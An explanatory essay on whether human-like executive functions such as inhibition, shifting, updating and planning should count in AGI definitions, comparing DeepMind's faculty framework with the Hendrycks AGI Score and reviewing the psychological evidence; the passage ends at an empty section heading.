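# Should Human-like Executive Function Be a Target for Measuring AI Capability?

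## What executive functions are and why their place in AI measurement is disputed

Executive functions are the mental abilities that organise thought and action to achieve a goal. The main ones are inhibition, shifting, updating and planning. People draw on them when habit would give the wrong result. For example, a driver who means to run an errand on the way home has to keep the errand in mind and override the usual route. *Executive Functions* (Diamond, 2012), a review of the field, describes a similar case in which this control lapses and the driver heads straight home, although she could have named the errand at once if asked. Research on these abilities grew out of work with patients who had frontal lobe damage and severe trouble regulating their own behaviour.

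The same abilities now appear in attempts to measure artificial intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, an AI system as broadly capable as a person, but definitions differ. One from a 2007 book included "autonomous self-control" alongside problem solving and learning. Recent definitions break AGI down into lists of human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists executive functions as one of ten faculties and compares a system's scores with those of a human sample.

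Should these abilities count toward general intelligence in a machine? And if people differ widely in them, whose level is the target?

### The four components and their tests

Diamond treats inhibition, working memory and cognitive flexibility as the core executive functions, and reasoning, problem solving and planning as higher-order abilities that build on them. Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, tested 137 college students on three narrower abilities: inhibition, shifting and updating. They left out planning because they wanted simple functions that they could define precisely. Terms vary by author, but "cognitive flexibility", "task switching" and "set-shifting" usually mean shifting. Working memory is the capacity to hold and manipulate a small amount of information while using it, and updating is one part of that capacity.

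Inhibition is holding back a habitual or prompted response when the goal calls for a different one. Its best-known test, the Stroop task, relies on the fact that literate adults read words almost automatically. In the task, people see the word "green" printed in red ink and must name the colour of the ink. The correct answer is "red", but having to hold back "green" makes people slower and leads to more mistakes.

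Miyake and colleagues mixed mismatched words of this kind with rows of coloured asterisks, which contain no word to read, and timed the spoken answers. Suppose a student takes 700 milliseconds on average to name the colour of the asterisks and 866 to name the ink colour of a mismatched word. The student's score is the difference, 166 milliseconds, which was also the average among their students. Psychologists call this slowdown an interference effect. The subtraction removes much of the difference between fast and slow speakers, so the score reflects the extra time each person needs because of the conflict. In a simpler test of inhibition, the go/no-go task, people press a button for every stimulus except a specified one. Pressing the button for that stimulus counts as a failure to hold back.

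Shifting means changing from one task or rule to another. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the participant must work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback and give it up when it stops working. The version in *Assessing the role of attentional inhibition and cognitive flexibility* has four reference cards: one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow squares and four blue circles. The participant matches each new card to one of the four by colour, number or shape, and learns only whether the match was right. After ten correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning.

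In this example, the rule has just changed from colour to number. The next card shows four red stars. The participant matches it by colour to the red triangle, and the screen reports an error. Only luck could have prevented this error, since nothing had signalled the change. The next card shows three green circles. Matching it to the two green stars repeats the colour rule, which no longer works, and a scorer would call this a perseverative error. Matching it to the four blue circles is also wrong, but it is a reasonable guess that the new rule is shape. Matching it to the three yellow squares is correct. Miyake and colleagues used perseverative errors as their main score, and they also told participants beforehand that the rule would change at some point.

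Updating is replacing the contents of working memory as new information arrives. In an n-back task, items appear one at a time and the participant judges whether each matches the item shown *n* steps earlier. If the letters in a 2-back task are K, T, K, K, the third letter is a match because the first was also K. The fourth is not, because the letter two steps back is T. Recognising K as a recent letter is not enough, so the participant has to remember the last two letters in order and drop the older ones. *Subdomains of executive function correlate with accuracy on a change detection task* (Norman, Conduit and colleagues, 2026) used abstract shapes instead of letters, each shown for two seconds with a two-second gap. Each block of 30 shapes contained eight true matches and six decoys that repeated the shape immediately before. The score was the percentage of correct answers over 60 presentations.

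Planning means working out, before acting, a sequence of actions that will reach a goal. The Tower of London, a test devised by the psychologist Tim Shallice, presents three balls on three rods and a picture of the arrangement to reach. The player moves one ball at a time. In the children's version that *The Long and Winding Road to Real-Life Experiments* describes, the rods hold three, two and one balls. An obvious first move is often a bad one. If the blue ball has to end up beneath the red one, putting the red ball in place first means taking it off again later. The adult version in *Metacognition in adult ADHD* has 28 problems with a limit of one minute each. The score is the number of problems solved in the fewest possible moves, excluding the easy practice problems at the start, so a trial-and-error solution that takes extra moves doesn't count.

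### General intelligence, ADHD and autism

"General intelligence" has a technical meaning in psychology that predates AI. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the tests have in common *g*. Because *g* is derived from patterns of difference between people, it describes who tends to outperform whom, but does not by itself identify the abilities a mind must have. In AI, "general intelligence" usually means competence across a wide range of tasks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that the AI debate has made little reference to the psychological literature, even though that literature contains a definition of general intelligence.

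Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC) is the main classification of these abilities. It comes from more than a century of statistical work on the correlations between tests, and nearly all major IQ tests now follow it, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025). CHC is a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory, processing speed and fluid reasoning (solving new problems without relying on learned knowledge) below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the base. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of 16 broad abilities, ranging from fluid reasoning to the sense of smell. The list includes short-term memory but not executive function under that name. An AI measure based on CHC therefore has to include executive functions under other headings or add them.

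Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and autism are developmental conditions. People with ADHD have persistent inattention, impulsiveness or restlessness that interferes with everyday life. Autistic people differ in how they communicate socially, have repetitive behaviour or intense, narrow interests, and are often unusually sensitive to sound, light or touch. Both groups are described as "neurodivergent", a term for people whose cognitive styles fall outside the statistical norm. Neither diagnosis implies a particular level of intelligence.

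They matter for AI measurement because someone has to choose which people a machine is compared with. Norman and colleagues' sample of 260 adults excluded anyone with a diagnosis of ADHD, autism, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. An experimenter may have good reasons for excluding them, but using those 260 people as the standard for a machine would set a different standard from using a sample of the whole adult population.

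### Function, manner and level

The phrase "human-like executive function" can refer to three different achievements, and a system may manage one without the others.

One standard is whether a system performs the function, meaning that its behaviour stays on the goal when something pulls it elsewhere. The evidence is the outcome, such as finishing an errand or sorting cards correctly after the rule has changed. Burnell and colleagues use this standard when they judge what a system can accomplish and leave open how it does so.

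Performing the function as people do is a stronger requirement, because it means showing the same errors and the same delays. A program that reads the colour value of a pixel would name the ink colour of a mismatched word as quickly as that of a row of asterisks. Its answers would all be right and its interference effect would be zero, because it has no reading habit to inhibit. Its Stroop score would be the same if it had the habit and inhibited it perfectly. Nearly all people bring the habit to the test, so for them a small interference effect is at least some sign of good control.

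Even people do not always need much executive control to get a good outcome. Diamond notes that many dieters keep fattening food out of sight, which reduces the self-control they need. Infants are more likely to find their way around a barrier to a toy if the barrier is opaque, because a visible toy tempts them to reach straight for it. Practice can also reduce the need for control. People who excel at a familiar task often use the lateral prefrontal cortex, the brain region that Diamond associates with executive functions, the least, although the best performers on a new task tend to use it the most. A high score on a well-practised task may therefore reveal little about executive control.

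Whether a system reaches a human level depends on which people take the test and where in their range the pass mark lies. Among the students tested by Miyake and colleagues, the Stroop effect ranged from 50 to 315 milliseconds, all of them human scores. The level of performance is also separate from the way a task is done. Diamond reports that three-year-olds can sort cards perfectly by colour or by shape, but keep using the first rule after the experimenter switches to the second, even while correctly stating the new one. Adults show a trace of the same inertia when they slow down after each switch, so the children perform in a human way, but far below an adult's level. A program that solved every Tower of London problem by checking all possible sequences of moves would score superbly with a method that no person uses.

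### The case for and the case against

The case for counting executive functions as part of general intelligence is that a system could have vast knowledge and sound reasoning and still be unable to finish a task. It might know the current rule but follow the old one, or start a long task without checking whether its steps lead to the goal. In a person, such failures would seem more basic than a lack of expertise. They also matter most in unfamiliar situations, where no stored routine fits, and handling those situations is a large part of what people want from a general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long, multi-step tasks, but they concede that the link between the faculties they describe and real-world performance still needs empirical work.

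Opponents can agree that finishing tasks matters and still reject human-like executive function as a measurement target. They see executive functions as remedies for human limitations, such as a working memory that holds only a few items, intrusive habits and wandering attention. A machine has different limitations and may need different remedies, in which case its score on a human test could reflect its resemblance to people more than its competence. Burnell and colleagues themselves think it likely that some aspects of human cognition are irrelevant to artificial systems. If what matters is whether a machine gets the work done, evaluators can measure that directly.

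Much of this reply concerns how a system performs executive functions, and a defender who asks only that it perform them can accept that. The objection from human differences concerns how well it must perform them. Most people would readily call someone with ADHD and poor inhibition generally intelligent. Anyone whose definition excludes a machine for the same weakness needs to explain why the machine must meet a requirement that the person does not.

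## How two definitions of AGI count executive functions

How much poor executive control counts against a machine depends on the definition of AGI. Two recent definitions differ on this even though both draw on human psychology. Burnell and colleagues make executive functions one of ten faculties that an AGI should match. Hendrycks and colleagues have no such category, but their 100-point score includes tests of planning, rule switching and working memory under other headings, with very unequal weights.

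### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues treat eight of their ten faculties as building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and regulating one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several building blocks. They hypothesize that a system with a marked weakness in any of the ten will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

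Executive functions comprise six abilities:

- goal setting and maintenance, which means forming goals and keeping hold of them so that they direct action
- planning
- inhibitory control (inhibition)
- cognitive flexibility (shifting)
- conflict resolution, or choosing an action when information, goals or possible responses conflict
- working memory, which the framework defines as manipulating information internally for a purpose

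Working memory is here and not under memory because, on this account, it coordinates memory, attention and sometimes reasoning.

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries of executive function are loose. They classify attentional control (focusing on what matters to the goal and ignoring the rest) under attention, but note that researchers often consider it an executive function. They put metacognitive control, which includes correcting one's own errors, under metacognition with a similar note. Their memory category includes remembering to carry out an intention at the right moment, as the driver with an errand must.

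These classifications could change a system's results. The Stroop task requires inhibitory control and conflict resolution, which here means choosing between two competing responses. It also requires ignoring an irrelevant word, which the framework calls perceptual inhibition and places under attention. A test builder could reasonably put the task under either executive functions or attention, and that choice would determine which faculty looked weak in a system that did badly on it.

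Evaluators can judge planning well enough by results alone, since a plan either reaches the goal or does not. Inhibition is harder to judge this way because a system can answer correctly without having a habit to suppress, as the program that reads pixel colours does. An evaluator would first have to show that the habit exists, perhaps by checking that the system gives the habitual answer when the instructions allow it.

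Tools cause a similar difficulty. Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate the whole system, including any built-in tools, because it is becoming impractical to separate a model from the software around it. They concede that a history test taken with internet access measures a system's ability to search, not its memory. A working-memory test has the same problem if the system can write intermediate results to a file. They would give human participants the same tools, but a person using a notepad doesn't show much working memory either.

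They also separate what a system can do from what it tends to do, and leave tendencies such as risk-taking outside the ten faculties. That distinction is hard to make for executive functions. Most people would say that someone who can plan when a tester asks, but seldom does so unprompted, has a planning problem.

Evaluators would first give the system a broad set of tasks, several for each faculty. The tasks should isolate particular abilities, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private so that no system has trained on the answers. A third party should audit them. The evaluators would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they would calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each of the ten faculties. These percentages form the system's cognitive profile. The protocol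 does not combine them into a total score, so a high result in memory cannot make up for a low one in executive functions.

A faculty's overall score can still hide a weakness. Burnell and colleagues leave open how to combine the tasks and describe simple aggregation as the easiest method. Suppose a system outperforms 95 per cent of people at planning, 5 per cent at inhibition and 50 per cent at each of the other four executive abilities. The plain average is 50, so the system looks like an ordinary adult even though it is poor at holding back habitual responses.

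### A hundred points without an executive domain

Hendrycks and colleagues do calculate a total, called the AGI Score. They give 10 points to each of ten domains drawn from CHC theory. Two are for long-term memory, one for storage and one for retrieval. The other eight are working memory, on-the-spot reasoning, speed, mathematics, general knowledge, literacy, auditory processing and visual processing. A system with all 100 points counts as an AGI. Their website for the definition groups the components under four headings, including "Central Executive", but they assign points by domain, not by heading.

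On-the-spot reasoning is defined as the deliberate but flexible control of attention to solve new problems for which old habits are not enough, a description that would suit executive functions quite well. But most of its points go to other abilities. Induction, tested with visual and verbal pattern puzzles, is worth 4 points. Deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people believe or want) are worth 2 each, and planning and "adaptation" are worth 1 each.

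The planning point requires at least 90 per cent on two existing benchmarks. One consists of puzzles about rearranging blocks, much like the Tower of London test. The other includes travel problems. In one, a traveller has 14 days and wants to spend 4 in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik, with each day of travel counting for both cities. The only direct flights connect London with each of the other two, and the traveller has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. London therefore has to come second and Bucharest last, so the trip runs from Reykjavik (days 1 to 7) through London (7 to 10) to Bucharest (10 to 14). This is certainly planning, but the problem supplies the goal and every constraint at the start, and nothing changes during the trip.

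To earn the adaptation point, a system must make fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The limit applies to all errors, not just perseverative ones, so a system could lose the point by guessing poorly as well as by continuing to use an old rule.

Working memory gets 10 points: 2 for text, 2 for sound, 4 for images and video, and 2 for tasks that combine media. Some items resemble laboratory tests. One is a 2-back task with simultaneous streams of pictures and sounds, where the pass mark is 85 per cent. In another, the system must keep track of a short list while adding, removing and reordering items. Others, such as answering questions about a film of up to three hours, are much less like laboratory tests.

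There is also one test of inhibition, though it is listed under long-term memory retrieval. There, 1 point goes to "naming facility", the ability to name common objects quickly, and the test for it is a Stroop effect of less than 90 milliseconds. This is an odd choice, because the subtraction used to calculate the Stroop effect cancels out much of the naming speed that the item is meant to measure. A program with no reading habit would pass easily, but the limit looks strict for people. It is little more than half the average among the students Miyake and colleagues tested, although the size of the effect depends on the version of the task.

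### Matching the two lists

The table lists the six abilities in DeepMind's framework next to the closest items in the AGI Score, with the points that GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) earned on those items.

| Executive function in DeepMind's framework | Closest item in the AGI Score | Points available | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal setting and maintenance | None | 0 | – | – |
| Planning | Planning | 1 | 0 | 1 |
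| Inhibitory control | Stroop test, under naming facility | 1, not in the total | No separate score | No separate score |
| Cognitive flexibility | Adaptation (card sorting) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict resolution | None, apart from the same Stroop test | 0 | – | – |
| Working memory | Working memory | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | | 12 | 2 | 5 |

The overlap is about 12 points of 100, or 13 with the Stroop item. That is close to a tenth, and executive functions are one of the ten entries in DeepMind's list, but 10 of the 12 points are for working memory, which is only one of DeepMind's six abilities. The 12 points also overstate the overlap, because DeepMind's definition requires a system to manipulate information, and several of the working-memory items test only recall. Without those items, the overlap would be around 7 points.

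GPT-5 scored 57 points overall and GPT-4 scored 27. On the overlapping items, GPT-5 earned 5 of 12 points (42 per cent), compared with 52 of the other 88 (59 per cent). This gap seems to come mostly from something other than weak executive control. Of the seven points GPT-5 lost on the overlapping items, only the one for card sorting is plainly about control. The other six were for working memory with sound, images or mixed media, while GPT-5 earned both points for working memory with text. One of the sound tasks asks a system to repeat a sentence in a deeper voice and turn it into a question, which a system could fail because of its speech software.

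The weights also affect how easy a failure is to notice. A system that could neither plan nor switch rules could still score 98. It would not be an AGI, since the definition requires all 100 points, but few people who saw the score would suspect that such basic abilities were missing. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that a high total can conceal a serious gap. They give the example of a system that scores 90 per cent overall but zero on long-term memory storage, which they compare to a person with amnesia, and they recommend publishing the scores for all ten domains alongside the total. Domain scores are less helpful for spotting a planning failure, because a system that could not plan at all could still score 9 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning.

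### Experiments and correlations

The two lists differ mainly because they are based on different kinds of evidence. Burnell and colleagues drew on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. Such research can show that two abilities are separate, for example by finding an injury that damages one and spares the other. A single patient who can no longer suppress habitual responses is some evidence that inhibition is a separate ability, even if healthy people differ little in it.

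Researchers who work from correlations, including those who developed CHC theory, look for groups of tests on which the same people do well and take each group as a sign of an underlying ability. This method can find only abilities in which people differ, and only when several tests measure the same differences. If every adult could keep a simple goal in mind for ten minutes, everyone would get the same score on a test of that ability. The score would correlate with nothing, so the ability would never appear in the hierarchy, even though a machine without it would be useless for most jobs.

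The two definitions differ in the same way on speed. The AGI Score gives it 10 points because it is a broad ability in CHC theory. Burnell and colleagues would still measure speed, but they leave it out of their ten faculties because a machine's speed depends partly on its hardware and network connection.

But not everything in the AGI Score comes from CHC theory. Hendrycks and colleagues link most of their reasoning and memory items to a named CHC ability, such as "attentional control" for the list-updating task. They name no such ability for planning or adaptation, which look more like additions to the theory than parts of it. They also decided how many points each item is worth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of rival AGI definitions, credits them for taking their ten domains from a theory that predates the dispute about AI, so nobody can quietly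 drop a domain after seeing a favoured system fail it. But it treats adapting the tests, setting the weights and certifying the results as discretionary choices that need disclosure.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend giving the ten domains equal weight. They prefer not to assume that any domain matters more than another, because scores on reasoning tests of this kind predict people's scores on other tests well but may not do so for AI systems. They accept that other weights could be reasonable. This position is sensible for the domains, but it doesn't justify counting induction four times as much as planning.

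Burnell and colleagues cite this definition among earlier efforts, which they say cover too little of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. The criticism of coverage is fair for executive functions, because the AGI Score does not test maintaining a goal and barely tests inhibition. However, it has specific tests and pass marks, and its authors have used it to score real systems.

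### The 2026 models and the claims of September

Those scores are now old. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used figures from the 2025 paper. Nobody seems to have published a score for a 2026 model, although the definition consists of tasks that anyone can give to a system and grade by hand.

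DeepMind's framework is less developed. The three profiles in the paper by Burnell and colleagues describe hypothetical systems. When they announced the framework in March 2026, they listed executive functions among the five abilities with the largest gap in available tests and launched a competition to build new tests.

The lack of scores mattered in September 2026, when industry leaders began to say that AGI had arrived. Axios titled its report on OpenAI's latest launch *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought "we're there" on AGI. On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, posted "AGI has arrived".

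Four days later, the AGI Society, which has a conference and journal on the subject, pointed out that neither man had specified a definition or a test. Its review, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), compares Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed, from Turing's imitation game to DeepMind's earlier Levels of AGI. It finds that no test is generally accepted and that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions.

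Some of Astra's reported results are impressive. It scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, but only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. None of these benchmarks measures executive functions directly. Completing a computer task with many steps does require some planning and some ability to keep track of the goal, so the OSWorld result is indirect evidence of both. Failures are harder to interpret, because a system can also fail by misreading the screen.

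More direct evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments with no written instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists goal-setting, and planning and execution, among the four components that the benchmark tests. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their card-sorting item as related to the same challenge. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. GPT-5's zero for adaptation is therefore a poor guide to current models. The gap between Astra's two scores is also relevant to the proposal to test whole systems, since the same model did far better when software spared it from reconstructing its earlier thinking.

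ARC Prize said that it was not calling Astra an AGI, even with a near-perfect benchmark result, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*. In the same article, the AI researcher Toby Walsh described the benchmark as a measure of fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which he considers a very specific part of AGI.

Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the Hendrycks definition, complained within hours of Huang's post that it contained "no evidence and no definitions". The criteria he put forward were ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, rather than the definition's 100-point score. They had agreed that success on eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of generality. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a post from the consultancy Forrester, accused him of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence.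 Forrester judged Astra by its own 2025 criteria of self-learning, collaboration and tool-building, which a system can meet without being tested for inhibition, and concluded that AGI had arrived in a barely competent form.

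## Whether executive functions are part of human general intelligence

Forrester's decision to leave inhibition out of its criteria would be easier to defend if inhibition had little to do with general intelligence in people. Psychologists have studied this for decades, mostly by giving the same people many tests and seeing which scores correlate. They have found a strong link between updating and intelligence. For inhibition and shifting, what they find depends a good deal on how they analyse the scores.

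### From test scores to abilities

A single test is a poor measure of an executive function. A Stroop score depends partly on inhibition, but also on how fluently someone reads and how easily they tell colours apart. Researchers address this problem with latent-variable analysis. They choose several tests that require the same ability but otherwise have little in common, and estimate what the scores share. They use this shared part, called a factor, to measure the ability, and then estimate how strongly the factors for different abilities correlate.

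A correlation of 0 means that two scores are unrelated, 1 means that they match perfectly, and a negative value means that high scores on one go with low scores on the other. Suppose, for illustration, that any two inhibition tests correlate at 0.36, as do any two shifting tests, and that any inhibition test correlates with any shifting test at 0.18. If the inhibition tests have only inhibition in common, the correlation between two of them is the product of their correlations with the inhibition factor. Each test must therefore correlate with the factor at 0.6, since 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The same goes for shifting. An inhibition test and a shifting test are related only through the two factors, so their correlation is 0.6 × *r* × 0.6, where *r* is the correlation between the factors. For this to equal 0.18, *r* must be 0.5.

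The two abilities therefore overlap much more than the correlation of 0.18 between individual tests suggests. A single test in this example is also a weak measure of the ability behind it, because the factor accounts for only 36 per cent (0.6 squared) of the differences between people's scores.

Real correlations are never this tidy, so researchers propose a model, such as one with three related factors, and check how closely the correlations it implies match the observed ones. They then see whether a rival model fits better.

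Miyake and colleagues gave their 137 students nine tests, three each for inhibition, shifting and updating. In the inhibition tests, students did the Stroop task, looked away from a sudden flash, and withheld a response when they got a signal. In one shifting test, they worked down a list of numbers, alternately adding and subtracting 3. In one updating test, they recalled the last four letters of a longer list.

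The individual tests correlated at 0.34 or less. The factors correlated more strongly, at 0.42 for inhibition and shifting, 0.56 for shifting and updating, and 0.63 for updating and inhibition. Models with a single factor behind all nine tests or with three unrelated factors fitted significantly worse than the model with three correlated factors. Miyake and colleagues concluded that the three abilities are distinct but related, which they called "unity and diversity". With only 137 students, though, the estimates were imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation between inhibition and shifting ran from 0.09 to 0.76, so the two could be nearly independent or strongly related.

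They also used the factors to examine what some older, more complicated tests measure. Card-sorting errors were related mainly to shifting. Scores on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle similar to the Tower of London, were related mainly to inhibition, so a good score on this apparent planning puzzle may partly reflect an ability to resist the obvious move. The ability to do two tasks at once had no clear relation to any of the three factors.

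### The missing inhibition factor

Friedman, Miyake and their colleagues later revised the model so that all nine tests reflect one common factor, the updating tests also reflect an updating factor, and the shifting tests also reflect a shifting factor. Inhibition has no separate factor because the common one already explained everything the inhibition tests shared, as Karr, Areshenkoff and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions: A Systematic Review and Re-Analysis*. Friedman and Miyake think the common factor is the ability to keep a goal active and use it to guide other mental processes. On this view, someone who reads out the word in a Stroop task has briefly failed to keep in mind the instruction to name the ink color.

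If they are right, DeepMind's framework separates goal maintenance from inhibitory control, which are hard to tell apart in human test scores. A machine might still have one without the other. It could restate its goal correctly at every step and still give the habitual answer, much as Diamond's three-year-olds stated the new sorting rule while following the old one.

But inhibition may lack a factor simply because its tests have little in common. In the adult samples that Karr and colleagues reanalysed, the average correlation between inhibition tests was only 0.16, compared with 0.30 for shifting tests and 0.38 for updating tests. Low reliability may partly explain the low correlation. Whatever the cause, even if a machine behaved just like a person, its score on one inhibition test would be weak evidence of how it would do on another.

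Karr and colleagues also doubted the models themselves. They reviewed studies of 46 samples and found that most supported some version of the scheme with inhibition, shifting and updating. Using the published correlations for 21 of the samples, they simulated 5,000 new samples from each and fitted seven models to every simulated sample. They counted a model as acceptable if it reached a proper solution and its fit passed a conventional threshold.

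None of the seven models did well consistently. In adult samples, the model with a common factor and two additional factors passed about 42 per cent of the time under lenient thresholds and no more than 17 per cent under strict ones. The original three-factor model passed between 25 and 32 per cent of the time under the lenient thresholds. For children and adolescents, a single-factor model did at least as well as more complex ones. Karr and colleagues suspect that many studies had too few participants and that journals preferred to publish models that happened to fit. Inhibition, shifting and updating remain useful categories for sorting tests, but an AI evaluator who scores them separately can't claim firm support from human data.

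Miyake and colleagues' list of three abilities is also incomplete, and they never claimed otherwise. Karr and colleagues cite a literature review that counted 68 named components of executive function and reduced them to 18 by removing overlaps.

### Links with intelligence tests

In *Not all executive functions are related to intelligence*, Friedman, Miyake and colleagues (2006) compared updating, inhibition and shifting with young adults' scores on measures of fluid intelligence and crystallised intelligence, which is the ability to use learned knowledge. Updating correlated strongly with the intelligence measures, but inhibition and shifting did not. Once they allowed for the overlap among the three abilities, the links between intelligence and both inhibition and shifting were small and not statistically significant.

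The revised model gives different results because it includes what used to count as inhibition in the common factor. *A cognitive neurogenetic approach to uncovering the structure of executive functions* compares the results Friedman's group obtained with this model to those from a new sample of 924 people aged 17 to 31, who took Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with visual patterns.

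| Part of executive function | Correlation with intelligence, Friedman's group | Correlation with Raven's test, 924 people |
|---|---|---|
| Common factor | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Updating only | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Shifting only | −0.24 | −0.07 |

In the larger sample, the common factor accounted for about a tenth of the differences in intelligence scores (0.32 squared). The result for Friedman's group, 0.51, is surprising because the 2006 analysis found only a weak link between inhibition and intelligence. Part of the explanation is that the common factor also includes whatever updating tests share with the rest, which the 2006 analysis could attribute to updating. Whether inhibition counts as part of intelligence may therefore depend on which ability gets credit for what inhibition and updating share.

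The negative figures for shifting are small, but Friedman and Miyake suggest that holding firmly to one goal can make it harder to move to another. Among the twins they had followed since infancy, those who as toddlers were better at obeying an instruction not to touch an attractive toy scored higher on the common factor at 17 but lower on the shifting factor. If people face this trade-off, a machine that beats most of them on every executive function would not resemble a typical person.

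Updating probably has the strongest link with intelligence because many reasoning problems require it. Someone working on a pattern puzzle has to keep one possible rule in mind while testing another, then discard whichever fails. Some of the overlap also arises because common IQ tests include tests of memory span. *Intelligence, creativity, and cognitive control* cites a meta-analysis in which the average correlation between working memory and intelligence scores was 0.48. Factor analyses have found higher correlations, occasionally close to 1.

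Friedman and colleagues suggested that intelligence tests do not equally cover the executive abilities that intelligent behaviour probably requires. They did not conclude that inhibition and shifting are irrelevant to intelligence. The weak correlation between inhibition and IQ scores could be a reason to leave inhibition out of a definition of AGI or a reason to distrust definitions built on IQ tests, and the correlation alone does not favour either reading.

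The link looks stronger in children. *A unitary executive function predicts intelligence in children* (2012) proposed that a single executive ability is related to intelligence at that age. In *Strong Genetic Overlap Between Executive Functions and Intelligence* (2016), Engelhardt, Mann and colleagues looked for the source of this link by giving 12 executive tests and an intelligence test to 811 twins and triplets aged 7 to 15. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If one twin's executive score predicts the other's intelligence score better in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs, genes probably account for part of the link.

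Engelhardt and colleagues found that genes accounted for most of this overlap. Once they had taken general executive ability into account, the remaining differences in general intelligence were all due to environment. This result held when they controlled for processing speed. However, some genetic differences in perceptual reasoning, a narrower ability, were separate from executive function. An earlier twin study of adolescents had found a genetic correlation of only 0.57 between IQ and general executive ability. Engelhardt and colleagues think that figure may be too low because the researchers measured the two a year apart. Even so, the overlap in children is weak evidence about the adults evaluators propose to compare machines with.

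### Executive tests in CHC theory

Psychologists have also asked whether executive functions need a separate place in CHC theory, the hierarchy of abilities on which the AGI Score is based. *Integrating the switching, inhibition, and updating model of executive function* (Jewsbury, Bowden and Strauss, 2016) reanalysed data from seven studies that had supported the three-factor model. The reanalysis found little evidence that updating is distinct from memory abilities already in the theory. Inhibition was not distinct from general speed, and shifting was distinct only as a narrow ability within speed.

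In *How Do Executive Functions Fit with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Model?*, Floyd, Bergeron and colleagues (2010) gave 100 children and adolescents a commercial set of executive function tests and a set of tests based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model. The executive function tests largely reflected general intelligence and the model's broad abilities rather than a separate executive ability.

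These results lend some support to leaving an executive domain out of the score, as Hendrycks and colleagues did. But the finding on speed is hard to apply to machines. Most inhibition and shifting scores in these studies are differences in reaction time, so it is unsurprising that they correlate with speed. A language model's answers to the same tasks are usually scored for accuracy, so whatever inhibition tests share with speed tests in people may have no counterpart in the model's score.

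### Patients with frontal lobe damage

In *Deficits in Strategy Application Following Frontal Lobe Damage in Man* (1991), Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with frontal lobe injuries who did well on intelligence tests. Shallice and Burgess sent them to a shopping street with a list of errands, such as buying a few items, finding out some facts and being at a certain place at a set time. The rules included spending as little as possible and not entering a shop without buying something. Although no single errand was difficult, the patients worked inefficiently, broke rules and left errands undone.

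During an IQ test, the examiner presents one problem at a time and says when to start and stop. The shopper has to decide what to do next, remember the appointment while doing something else, and notice when a plan has gone wrong. Miyake and colleagues, citing Shallice and Burgess, note that some patients with frontal damage have no difficulty with the standard executive tests either. A machine could presumably also pass a card-sorting test and a block puzzle but manage a morning of errands badly.

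Three patients can show that such a split is possible, but not how common it is. Most people with frontal damage also lose some fluid intelligence, which could lower their executive scores. *Executive Function and Fluid Intelligence after Frontal Lobe Lesions* (Roca, Parr and colleagues, 2010) compared patients with healthy people to test whether any executive deficit remained after accounting for differences in fluid intelligence.

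The patients did worse than healthy people on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, but no worse than their fluid intelligence would predict. The same was true of verbal fluency, a test of how many words someone can produce from a given letter. But the patients did worse than their fluid intelligence would predict at explaining proverbs, recognising social blunders, and the Hotel Task. In the Hotel Task, participants have to divide a short period among several office jobs, each too long to finish, and remember to press a button at set times. Like the shopping errands, it requires people to organise their own time.

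*Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex* reports a similar split within a single test. In frontal patients, the number of words produced correlated with fluid intelligence at 0.35, but the number of times they broke the test's rules did not correlate significantly (0.18). This difference is weak evidence, though, because the 0.35 only just reached statistical significance and the gap between the two figures could easily be due to chance.

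The AGI Score tests rule switching only with card sorting, and Roca and colleagues found that fluid intelligence explained their patients' whole deficit on that test. If the same held for machines, the adaptation point would mostly repeat what the reasoning items measure. A task like the Hotel Task would add more information, but the AGI Score has no such item.

### Three views and what they imply for weights

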